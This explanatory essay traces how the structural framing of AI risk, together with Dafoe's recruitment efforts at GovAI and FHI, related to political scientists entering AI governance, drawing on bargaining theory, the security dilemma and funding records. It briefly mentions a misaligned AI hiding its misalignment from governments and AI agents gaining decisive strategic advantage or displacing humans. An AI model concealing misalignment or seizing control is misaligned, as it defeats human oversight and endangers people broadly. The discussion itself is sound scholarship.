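# How the structural framing of AI risk drew international relations and political science scholars into AI governance

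## Background: three kinds of AI risk and what scholars of war and institutions study

AI governance is the study and practice of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. From about 2016 it attracted scholars of international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies war, peace, diplomacy and cooperation between states. Allan Dafoe, for example, wrote about reputation and honour as motives for war before he directed an Oxford centre on AI. Why did people trained to study wars and treaties start to work on AI risk, and did the way others described the risk bring them in?

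The structural framing attributes much of the danger from AI to competition between companies and between states, and to institutions too weak to restrain it. These topics are closer to the subject matter of international relations than faulty machines or malicious users are, so the framing may have drawn scholars from that field into AI governance. Checking this requires some terms from both fields.

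### Accidents, misuse and structure

Accident risk is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits a pedestrian. Misuse risk is harm from a person using AI for unethical, usually malicious, ends. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician to disrupt an election is misusing a system that works as it should. Structural risk is harm that arises because AI changes the incentives people face, or because existing incentives push people to build or use AI unsafely. If AI made missile submarines easier to track, a government that feared losing its submarines would have a reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis, even though no system had failed and nobody had misused one.

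Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the structural category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the website Lawfare. At least one large AI developer, Google DeepMind, has since taken it up, and Dafoe was working there by then. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind divide the dangers of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks; misalignment and mistakes are both accident risks in the older vocabulary. They call a risk structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm. They set structural risks aside because the remedy is often a new norm or institution, which a developer can hardly create alone. Political scientists study norms and institutions, but the first of them had come to AI governance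 years before this paper appeared.

Writers disagree about whether structural risk is a separate category of AI risk or a perspective on all of it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, treats structural risks as those that the division into accidents and misuse leaves out, but adds that social factors also shape accident and misuse risks. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a co-written forum post, Whittlestone prefers to call it a perspective. On that view, one can ask which incentives made any harm likely, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

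In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's potential) is structural, as with climate change, and complained that the word "accident" lets negligent developers off. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the word can do the opposite, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers need only be more careful, and will miss the incentives that push developers towards less caution.

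Whittlestone's reading seems more useful for understanding why the idea might appeal to outsiders. The structural view added a few harms to the list, such as the submarine case, but it mostly raised a different question about harms already on the list, one that social scientists had long asked about other things.

### Explaining by agents and by structure

Scholars who explain an event by its agents focus on what the people involved wanted, what they knew, and how careful they were. Those who explain it by structure focus on the situation those people were in, and expect that most others would have done much the same in it.

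Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the difference with the railways of 1914. One prominent but contested account of the First World War holds that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, so that largely defensive decisions helped to produce a general war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and on this account more caution from individual generals would not have changed much.

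Dafoe made a similar point about the combustion engine in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre on existential risk that closed in 2024. The engine brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, yet it is hard to trace these to any particular person's or group's negligence or malice. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If any of a thousand hikers might set off an avalanche, stopping one does little good, and it makes more sense to ask why the trail crosses such a steep slope.

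### How political scientists work

Political scientists study how people gain, use and limit power, and how institutions such as legislatures, courts and treaties affect what people do. International relations (IR) scholars study the same things in relations between states. They use several methods, often in the same paper.

In a case study, a scholar reconstructs one decision in detail from documents and historians' work. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) does this for the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese commanders had good intelligence on Russian weakness in Northeast Asia and knew how good their own untested army was. They could not persuade the Russians by announcing this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. Russia, confident of its strength, refused to make concessions.

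Statistical work looks for patterns across many cases. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites data showing that the 78 international wars of 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He uses the long wars as evidence against the theory that ignorance of the enemy keeps people fighting, because after a few years both sides usually know each other's strength quite well.

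Surveys collect the judgements of officials, experts or the public. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's comments and may revise their answers. One participant revised their scores after concluding that quite severe harms could be traced to competition, through corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy.

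A formal model sets out in mathematics who the players are, what each can do and how much each values each outcome. The modeller then works out what the players would do. *In the shadow of power* (Powell, 1999) argues for using such models to study conflict, and for more dialogue between the people who build them and the people who collect evidence.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In IR, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them, not that their relations are chaotic. *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) cites the philosopher Brian Barry's view that states have ample room to form stable expectations of one another, especially in economic matters. Much of the field concerns how they do so. For instance, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) examines how states that deal with each other repeatedly can reward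 cooperation and punish cheating, provided they can tell the two apart.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells a story from Rousseau that illustrates the trouble anarchy causes. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave is better off leaving first, and voicing the suspicion makes matters worse.

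Jervis also found this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only one of Britain and Russia built a line, that country would gain an advantage. If both built, both would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid a German port or cut off a German colony. When Germany built a fleet before 1914, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were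 partly right but overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* ranks his article among the most important IR works of recent decades.

Jervis thought the dilemma was worse in some situations than in others. It eases when a state can survive being cheated, and it depends partly on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. He also gave a domestic example. Most white Rhodesians in the 1970s would stay if most others stayed, but if many were going to leave, each wanted to leave early, because those who left late would get less for their property. He argued that a proposal to guarantee a fair price to anyone who left would make people more likely to stay, without changing what they wanted, because they would lose less by leaving late.

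### Bargaining failure and commitment problems

Fearon thought arguments like these did not fully explain war. Anarchy means nothing prevents war, and the security dilemma may well produce arms races, but war is destructive, and two states that foresee the losses should prefer to settle.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war six times in ten, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10), so any peaceful division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if the territory is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both states will accept a deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Such deals exist as long as war is costly and neither state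 enjoys a gamble for its own sake, so a theory of war has to explain why rational leaders fail to reach one.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why states fight even when a deal would benefit both sides. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff, as with Japan in 1904. The other is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. He pictures two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise. States face the same problem when a surprise attack gives a large advantage. If striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no division of the prize is safe from a sudden attack.

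Shifting power creates a more common version of this problem. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* explains the mechanism, which is also central to the account of war in his 1999 book. In an invented example, two states share benefits worth 1 a year. Each year's delay reduces a benefit's value by a tenth, so the benefits total 10 if the states stay at peace. War would destroy a fifth of that total and leave 8 for the winner. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 5.6 to it. Next year its chance falls to 30 per cent, and fighting will be worth only 2.4.

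A peaceful split of 6 for the declining state and 4 for the rising state would leave both better off than war, but the rising state cannot credibly promise it. The rising state can give up all of this year's benefits, worth 1, but from next year it will have no reason to concede more than the 2.4 the declining state could then get by fighting. Its best credible offer is worth about 3.2 today, which is less than the declining state expects from fighting now. The declining state therefore attacks, even though both sides know each other's strength exactly and can see a better deal.

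Fearon interprets Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 partly in this way. Even without expecting an invasion, German and Austrian leaders could fear that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and they could put little trust in a Russian promise not to. Similarly, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 because the Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more. Fearon thinks the prospect of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

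These ideas apply to AI with little adjustment. Dafoe's Future of Humanity Institute essay cites Powell's 1999 book on commitment problems and Jervis's 1978 article on the offense-defense balance when it lists ways AI could help cause a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the period before one state builds AI far beyond human ability. Companies also face a tension between safety and speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. A government can in principle regulate all the firms in its territory at once, but nobody can do the same for governments. The theory therefore fits the problem well, but this is weak evidence about scholars' motives. Dafoe was an IR scholar before he wrote about AI, and he may simply have described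 it in terms he already knew.

### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why IR scholars and political scientists came to AI governance. The framing explanation is that once writers had recast AI risk as a product of competition and weak institutions, it became a problem that IR scholars recognised and knew how to study. The second is recruitment, in which people worried about existential risk sought out social scientists and offered them posts, money and colleagues. Dafoe's Future of Humanity Institute essay lends this some support, since he estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside its findings, in benefits such as bringing in varied expertise and training junior researchers. The third is world events. By February 2019, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, the US Congress had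 created a national security commission on AI, and the Pentagon had asked for ethical principles for its own use of AI. With military AI and rivalry with China in the news, security scholars might have followed their usual subject matter into AI however the risk was framed. All three explanations can be partly true. For example, a recruiter can use the framing to persuade a sceptical political scientist whose department is already interested in AI because of the news. The order of events helps to separate the explanations, because a framing can attract only people who have encountered it. The group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale in 2016, three years before the Lawfare essay named structural risk.

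## The case that AI risk comes from competition and weak institutions

In early 2019 most people who wrote about risks from AI sorted them into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this useful, but thought it drew attention to the last step in the chain of causes behind a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. The usual remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals, also applied to that last step. The chain is often much longer, and governments can also intervene at earlier steps.

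To decide whether to look for earlier causes of a harm, one can ask whether a user with better motives or a more patient and skilled engineer would have made it much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same.

It is hard to show that a given case fits this assumption, even the railways of 1914. General staffs wrote the timetables, so one could argue that they should have made them more flexible. The structural reply is that each staff feared a rival would mobilise faster, but then the rivalry explains more than the railways do. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can start treating technology as the driver of events without noticing, which is easy to do with the railway story.

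### AI's effect on structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe first ask whether AI could push even competent and well-meaning leaders into risky choices. Analysts had studied this most thoroughly for nuclear weapons, and the trackable submarines are one example. Deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let a state retaliate. Better data collection and processing might expose missiles and command systems as well as submarines, and a war that broke out as a result might not involve any AI systems.

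Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that even a suspected ability to destroy an enemy's arsenal could upset deterrence. So AI might raise the risk of war before it could find the submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is.

Their second example is cyber operations. States already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis, partly to learn what a rival is preparing. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to attack. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, the pressure to break in early increases.

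The same reasoning applies outside security. If AI gives big companies a growing cost advantage, markets may become monopolies without anyone breaking a rule. If AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and sell, people may lose some of their privacy, again without anyone breaking a rule. Economists and lawyers have at least as much to say about these harms as IR scholars do.

### Structure's effect on AI

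Zwetsloot and Dafoe then ask the reverse question, whether existing incentives cause harms that look like plain accidents. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the brittleness of such cars' vision systems. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

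More or better engineers might have helped, but a better vision system would not have, since the car had detected the victim in time. Someone also had to change the pressures that made switching off the brake seem sensible.

Some of those pressures came from the market and some from careers inside the company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) examines the internal pressures by comparing AI developers with the organisations behind three earlier technological disasters. It argues that developers may drift towards failure without negligence or malice. On this account, a company can complete every red-teaming exercise and model evaluation and still drift, because the organisational habits that cause the drift also affect how its staff carry out the evaluations. If that is right, some structural risk would remain even if a developer had no rivals. Sociologists of organisations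 would then be the obvious people to study that risk, and a theory of relations between states would help little.

Such a theory is more useful when the competitors are governments. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. He was describing a safety-performance tradeoff, in which making a system safer makes it slower, weaker or later to arrive. No higher authority could make both sides choose the safer system.

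### The call for social scientists and historians

People worried about misuse were learning from biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can be used for good or harm, and people worried about accidents were turning to machine learning engineers. At the end of the essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join them in working on AI policy, because many of these scholars study how climate change, segregation or war can come about without anyone intending it. They complained that social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI, with some exceptions, especially in economics.

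They also asked for more work on collective norms and institutions. For these to succeed, states would have to agree on the problem and on specific limits, find technical means to monitor those limits, and be able to punish violators. They took the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this.

This is direct evidence that two of the people who developed the framing meant it to bring in social scientists, but weaker evidence that any came because of it. If social scientists were still scarce in February 2019, neither recruitment nor the news had drawn many of them by then. The vocabulary did spread. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal analysis of the EU's AI law, sorts risks into accidents, misuse and structure, and cites the essay for the last. But a lawyer's use of the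 category doesn't show that any political scientist changed fields.

### Three views of advanced AI

Dafoe's 2020 Future of Humanity Institute essay connects the structural argument to a disagreement about what advanced AI will be like. He wrote it mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future. Many of them held what he calls the superintelligence perspective, in which the main danger is an AI agent far more capable than humans. Such an agent might improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. If this is likely to happen soon, it makes sense to concentrate on helping the few groups that might build the agent to have the best safety expertise and organisation.

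Dafoe accepts that a superintelligent agent could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but he does not think a catastrophe requires one. On the ecology perspective, the world fills with many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. He cites Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace biological humans from the economy without any single moment when a superintelligence takes over.

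The third perspective treats AI as a general purpose technology that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy and changes it over decades. Dafoe had already presented AI this way in his slides for a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. On this view, even fairly mundane AI could increase inequality, make repression easier, shift military power and undermine nuclear stability. He thought this perspective was the closest of the three to how most economists and policy analysts saw AI.

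The choice between these perspectives affects which experts are needed. If the danger comes from one machine in one laboratory, a historian of arms control has little to add until rival laboratories start to race. On the ecology and general purpose technology perspectives, risk is spread over many scenarios, and how each one turns out depends heavily on existing social systems. Judging whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, for example, requires understanding deterrence, command systems and undersea sensors as well as AI. Dafoe compares this indirect work to anti-smoking policy, which can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

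A reader of the essay doubted that such varied problems belong in one field, since studying nuclear weapons does not seem to tell us much about inequality. This seems right, so a broad view of AI risk gives a reason to involve many kinds of social scientist, but it gives IR scholars a special claim only on the parts that concern rivalry between states.

The essay also argues that if competitors will trade safety for speed, they may give up anything else they value, including privacy and equality, whenever protecting it would hurt their performance. Dafoe calls this value erosion. Another reader objected that competition often improves safety, because car buyers and parents will pay extra for it. The reader thought AI was different because an unsafe system also endangers people who never bought it.

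Dafoe replied that by safety he meant only the part that does not help a competitor win. He described competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises with extra effort while its rival's effort stays fixed. If the contest is a lottery, or one side is too far behind to catch up, extra effort gains nothing. If the two are closely matched, extra effort can greatly improve the chance of winning, which gives each a strong reason to move resources from other goals into winning. He argued that a competitor may rationally accept more danger even if it alone bears that danger. The reader was right that "competition reduces safety" is too simple, and researchers use formal models of technology races to try to work out when it holds.

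### What IR scholars could recognise

The structural framing let IR scholars recognise questions about AI risk as ones their field already had theories and evidence for. The right-hand column below restates concerns from the 2019 and 2020 essays.

| Concept in IR | The question before AI | The question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Can a state tell a rival's defensive preparations from preparations to attack? | Does AI make defensive and offensive actions harder to tell apart? |
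| Nuclear deterrence | Would enough weapons survive a first strike to allow retaliation? | Could AI help a state find its rival's submarines and missiles? |
| Offense-defense balance | Is it easier to take territory or to hold it? | Will AI help those who break into networks more than those who protect them? |
| Commitment problem | Will a rising state keep its promises once it is stronger? | Could AI shift power so much that today's bargains stop being credible? |
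| Private information | Do rivals misjudge each other's strength or resolve? | Will AI make states more uncertain about one another? |
| Cooperation under anarchy | How can states keep an agreement that nobody enforces? | Could states monitor limits on AI and punish those who break them? |

Very little in the right-hand column requires knowing how a neural network works, at least to get started. By contrast, a political scientist would have no method for answering a typical question about accidents, such as how to make a learning system behave reliably in situations it has never encountered.

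Existing political science theory fit competition better than it fit the nature of the technology. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, points out that the major theories of military innovation concern fairly narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and that political scientists had, with few exceptions, not theorised about general purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe had to draw on economists' work to explain how electricity changed armies. Scholars who accepted the structural framing therefore still had some theory to develop.

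### Competition and technological determinism

Dafoe had worked out the core of the argument before he wrote about AI governance. His early research, published in 2015, was about technological determinism, a group of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes societies more than they shape it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he recalled starting his doctorate in a Cornell department where scholars held the opposite view, social constructivism. They studied inventions in detail and found people with competing ideas and many dead ends, but no sign that the technology dictated the outcome. They told him that nobody serious defended determinism.

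Dafoe came to think that both sides could be right at different scales. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks, and dismiss a colleague who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern but still has to explain it. Dafoe explained the large patterns in the history of technology by military and economic competition. Historians had argued that a new technology merely opens a door, without forcing anyone through it, and he replied that competition "forces us through".

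Any group may ignore a new technology. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others come under pressure, and in time they either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over long periods, the ways of life that compete well spread, whether or not the people living them would have chosen them. Wars are rare, but leaders imagine losing one and adjust beforehand.

His main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was largely forgotten. This lasted about 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. The interviewer, Rob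 Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could go its own way for so long only because the sea protected it. This fits the theory, which predicts that states have more freedom of choice where rivals cannot easily reach them.

Dafoe agrees that few cases are this clear, and he chose it for that reason. Milner and Solstad provide a broader test in *Technological Change and the International System*, which tracks the use of twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in the international system, a condition Milner and Solstad interpret as stronger competition between states. They argue that new technology hurts established interests at home, which lobby against it, and that leaders overrule this opposition when they are more afraid of foreign rivals.

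The history of tractors and telephones supports the claim that competition speeds adoption. It does not show that adoption was harmful, and many people welcomed the telephone. The argument about AI also depends on the claim that the fastest way to adopt it is dangerous, which cannot be established from the history of earlier technologies.

Wiblin also objected that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, does not design its cities for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal, but said that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. Constructivists object that people who describe advanced AI as inevitable discourage citizens from imagining anything else. Dafoe answers that reformers do better if they know where the system will resist them. Both could be true, and governments may well start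 a race because they believe they are already in one.

Dafoe had a theory of how competition overrides choice before he applied it to AI. He then helped write the structural framing, so it can hardly have been what attracted him to AI governance. If the framing drew in political scientists, they were those who came after him.

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe took the argument further than either essay does. Even if researchers solved alignment, so that AI systems did what the people deploying them intended, great powers could still use those systems against each other, and their conflicts have been among the worst things to happen to humanity. If researchers solved only 90 per cent of the problem but states coordinated well, states could use AI only as far as they trusted it. He concluded that global coordination is close to both necessary and sufficient for a good outcome, while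 alignment is neither.

He calls this a strong claim. The second half seems much easier to dispute than the first, because it depends on people knowing where the safe limits lie. Earlier in the interview he mentioned that a misaligned system might hide its misalignment, in which case well-coordinated governments could agree on the wrong limits.

### Criticisms of the category

Even people who accept most of this disagree about whether "structural risk" is a useful name for it. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger objected mainly to the older pair of terms. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. If they caused a disaster, "misuse" would be the wrong word because they didn't intend it, and "accident" would fit poorly because they knew the risk. Shah replied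 that "structural" can make a company seem less to blame than "accident" does, which is a real drawback of the new term.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the old distinction between accidents and misuse on other grounds. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody will order it to, so he needs a word for the case in which nobody wanted that result. He agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. If two countries at war each told an AI system to win, both systems obeyed, and everyone died in the crossfire, he would call it neither an accident nor misuse. Byrnes and Krueger can both be right about the terms they need, because Byrnes wants to describe the kind of event to expect and Krueger wants to explain why it would happen.

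Whittlestone and Sam Clarke tried to make the idea more precise by separating AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from other risks that AI makes worse, such as AI speeding up biotechnology that then reaches people who want to do harm. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, but some cases involve neither. For example, competent people with no bad intentions might gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up with their rivals.

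A commenter objected that the engineers who switched off Uber's brake must have known the car would probably be less safe, so the crash should not be called simply an accident. Clarke largely agreed, and by then he thought the whole scheme mostly added needless abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and it is unclear what it means for a harm to be "mostly" one of these.

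A commenter on the post recommended a legal scale that runs from intent, through harm as a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance one should have known about), to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The scale describes the Uber engineers' conduct better than "accident" or "misuse" does. But every step concerns what some person knew or should have known, which leaves no way to say that others in the same position would have done the same. Someone designing a treaty needs to be able to say that, even if a court may not.

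Kilian instead added more categories. He defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, and divides them into three classes. The first starts with social conditions, as when a race leads a company to release an untested model. The second starts with the AI system, as when social media algorithms polarise voters. The third consists of feedback loops. For instance, distrust of China's programme for sharing civilian research with its army contributed to American limits on chip sales, which sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. He traces all three classes to trust, power and incentives, at every level from individuals to the whole world.

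The feedback class is a useful addition because arms races and security dilemmas are feedback loops. The boundaries are less convincing. Races appear both as a prior cause and as a loop, and using AI to design a bioweapon counts as a structural risk though it is a clear case of misuse. Kilian admits that the classification has a chicken-and-egg problem and that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. A definition this wide excludes very little, so it is less useful to a political scientist than the narrower question of what the Uber engineers stood to lose by leaving the brake on.

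## The Oxford group that became GovAI, and the view that recruitment came before the framing

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe named structural risk in February 2019, Dafoe had already led the AI research group now called GovAI for more than two years, with much of the funding coming from donors worried about human extinction. The recruitment explanation rests on this order of events, in which the search for scholars came before the vocabulary. The group's history supports much of this explanation, although it is less clear who recruited whom.

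### From Bostrom's book to a group at Yale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with a grant that could pay a few people for three years. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he wanted people who could work across disciplines and in areas that had no clear method yet. In 2013 he and two FHI colleagues wrote a formal model of a race to build AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is mostly about machines far more capable than humans, but it also has chapters on decisive strategic advantage and on worlds in which no single power dominates. FHI was therefore working on competition before Dafoe had any connection with it.

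*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018) gives Dafoe's own account of how that connection began. He had followed AI since he was an undergraduate, but planned to start working on it only once he had tenure at Yale. He used to tell friends there was still time, because computers could not beat people at the board game Go. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached that level in 2016, Dafoe contacted Bostrom. This counts against the recruitment explanation, because FHI's first prominent IR scholar approached the institute himself. It doesn't support the framing explanation either, because AlphaGo's success prompted him to make contact.

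In 2016 he started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale and recruited researchers to it. One founding member, Ben Garfinkel, had studied physics and philosophy. In *Fireside Chat*, a conversation between Garfinkel and Anderljung, both on the group's staff, Garfinkel says he came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He began a doctorate in IR only later, because he wanted a qualification closer to governance than physics. His existing worry about AI led him to IR, so the recruitment explanation has the direction wrong in his case.

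### The 2017 talk on grand strategy

At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe explained how the study of war had led him to AI. Small wars are the most common, but the two world wars account for most of the battle deaths on record. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but not negligible. If that pattern extends to wars larger than any so far, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. Some of his colleagues thought democracy, trade and nuclear weapons had made great-power war obsolete. He replied that they should not round a small probability down to zero.

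Dafoe then estimated how many people might live in the future. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion lives to come. Reducing the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then be worth a thousand lives. He said nobody should take such numbers too seriously, but he thought they showed why anything that might cause extinction, including AI, deserved attention.

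Dafoe described a conjecture that AI alignment might not be very hard if developers had time to test a finished system, as drug companies test a medicine before selling it, but might be almost impossible without that time. If the conjecture is right, alignment depends heavily on whether developers have the time and the incentive to test, and a race between developers could deprive them of both.

Dafoe told the audience that he was a scholar of international relations and asked people with virtually every kind of skill to get involved. But he was speaking to effective altruists, many of whom already cared about extinction. The talk is good evidence that the group was recruiting in 2017, but much weaker evidence that it was recruiting political scientists specifically.

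### The move to Oxford, and who paid

Dafoe's work moved to FHI in stages, which is why sources disagree about when GovAI began. In a 2021 announcement, GovAI gave its founding date as 2018 and explained in a footnote that it had succeeded the Yale group of 2016 and an Oxford programme of 2017. On its current website, GovAI says it was founded at Yale in 2016 and became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. The people started working together in 2016 and adopted the name in 2018, so 2016 is the more useful date for studying who recruited whom.

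The money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made advanced AI one of its priorities. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* describes two gifts from July 2017 that paid for Dafoe's research, his move to Oxford for part of the following year and two full-time assistants. Open Philanthropy listed the gifts under the heading "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It later made another gift to Oxford for the same research.

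| Funder | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, July 2017 | $299,320 | Dafoe's research, through Yale |
| Open Philanthropy, after the Yale gifts | £323,646 (about $430,000) | Dafoe's research at FHI, through Oxford |
| Open Philanthropy, by the end of 2018 | £13.3 million | FHI as a whole |
| Future of Life Institute, by the end of 2018 | $276,000 | Dafoe's governance programme |
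| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, by the end of 2018 | $250,000 | Joint work with the researcher Baobao Zhang |

GovAI listed the last three figures in a single sentence of its 2018 annual report, so readers could easily mistake the £13.3 million for the group's own budget. GovAI did not say how much of that sum reached its researchers. The grants for Dafoe's own programme come to about $1 million, plus whatever share he had in the joint grant with Zhang.

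The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) reproduces Dafoe's case for the institute's grant. He argued that safe AI development would require institutions that did not exist, and that the need to design them had inspired very little academic work. He proposed to study Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that might guide states' choices. Most of these topics would have been familiar to international relations scholars.

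The funder also looked beyond IR scholars. In May 2017, two months before the Yale gifts, it gave a law school $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance, about five times what it gave Yale, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. It seems to have wanted people who understood institutions in general, including scholars of war.

GovAI was also small, with five full-time researchers at the end of 2018. It reported seven researchers and sixteen affiliates and collaborators a year later, and nine researchers and twenty-one affiliates and collaborators by the end of 2020. A group this size could not hire many political scientists, but it could invite them. In 2019, the political scientists Robert Trager, Sarah Kreps and Joslyn Barnhart visited, and Michael Horowitz gave a public talk on autonomous weapons.

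### The research agenda

Dafoe had a first draft of a research agenda by July 2017, the month of the Yale gifts, and published the full version, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), thirteen months later. He wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism. He focused on extreme risks because these readers did, and he emphasized risks over opportunities partly because markets are often less likely to address risks than opportunities.

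Dafoe divided the field into three clusters, which he compared to parts of planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like working out what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might end up harming one another. Research on ideal governance is like working out the best master plan if everyone could agree to cooperate. Dafoe admitted that this last cluster was the least developed.

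The technical and political clusters overlap on the question of how much safety costs. Dafoe called the problem easy if preventing catastrophe would add 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system, medium at 10 to 100 per cent, and hard above that. The world may need radical new institutions if safety is expensive and a small lead over rivals brings a large gain, but it may manage without them if both the cost and the gain are small.

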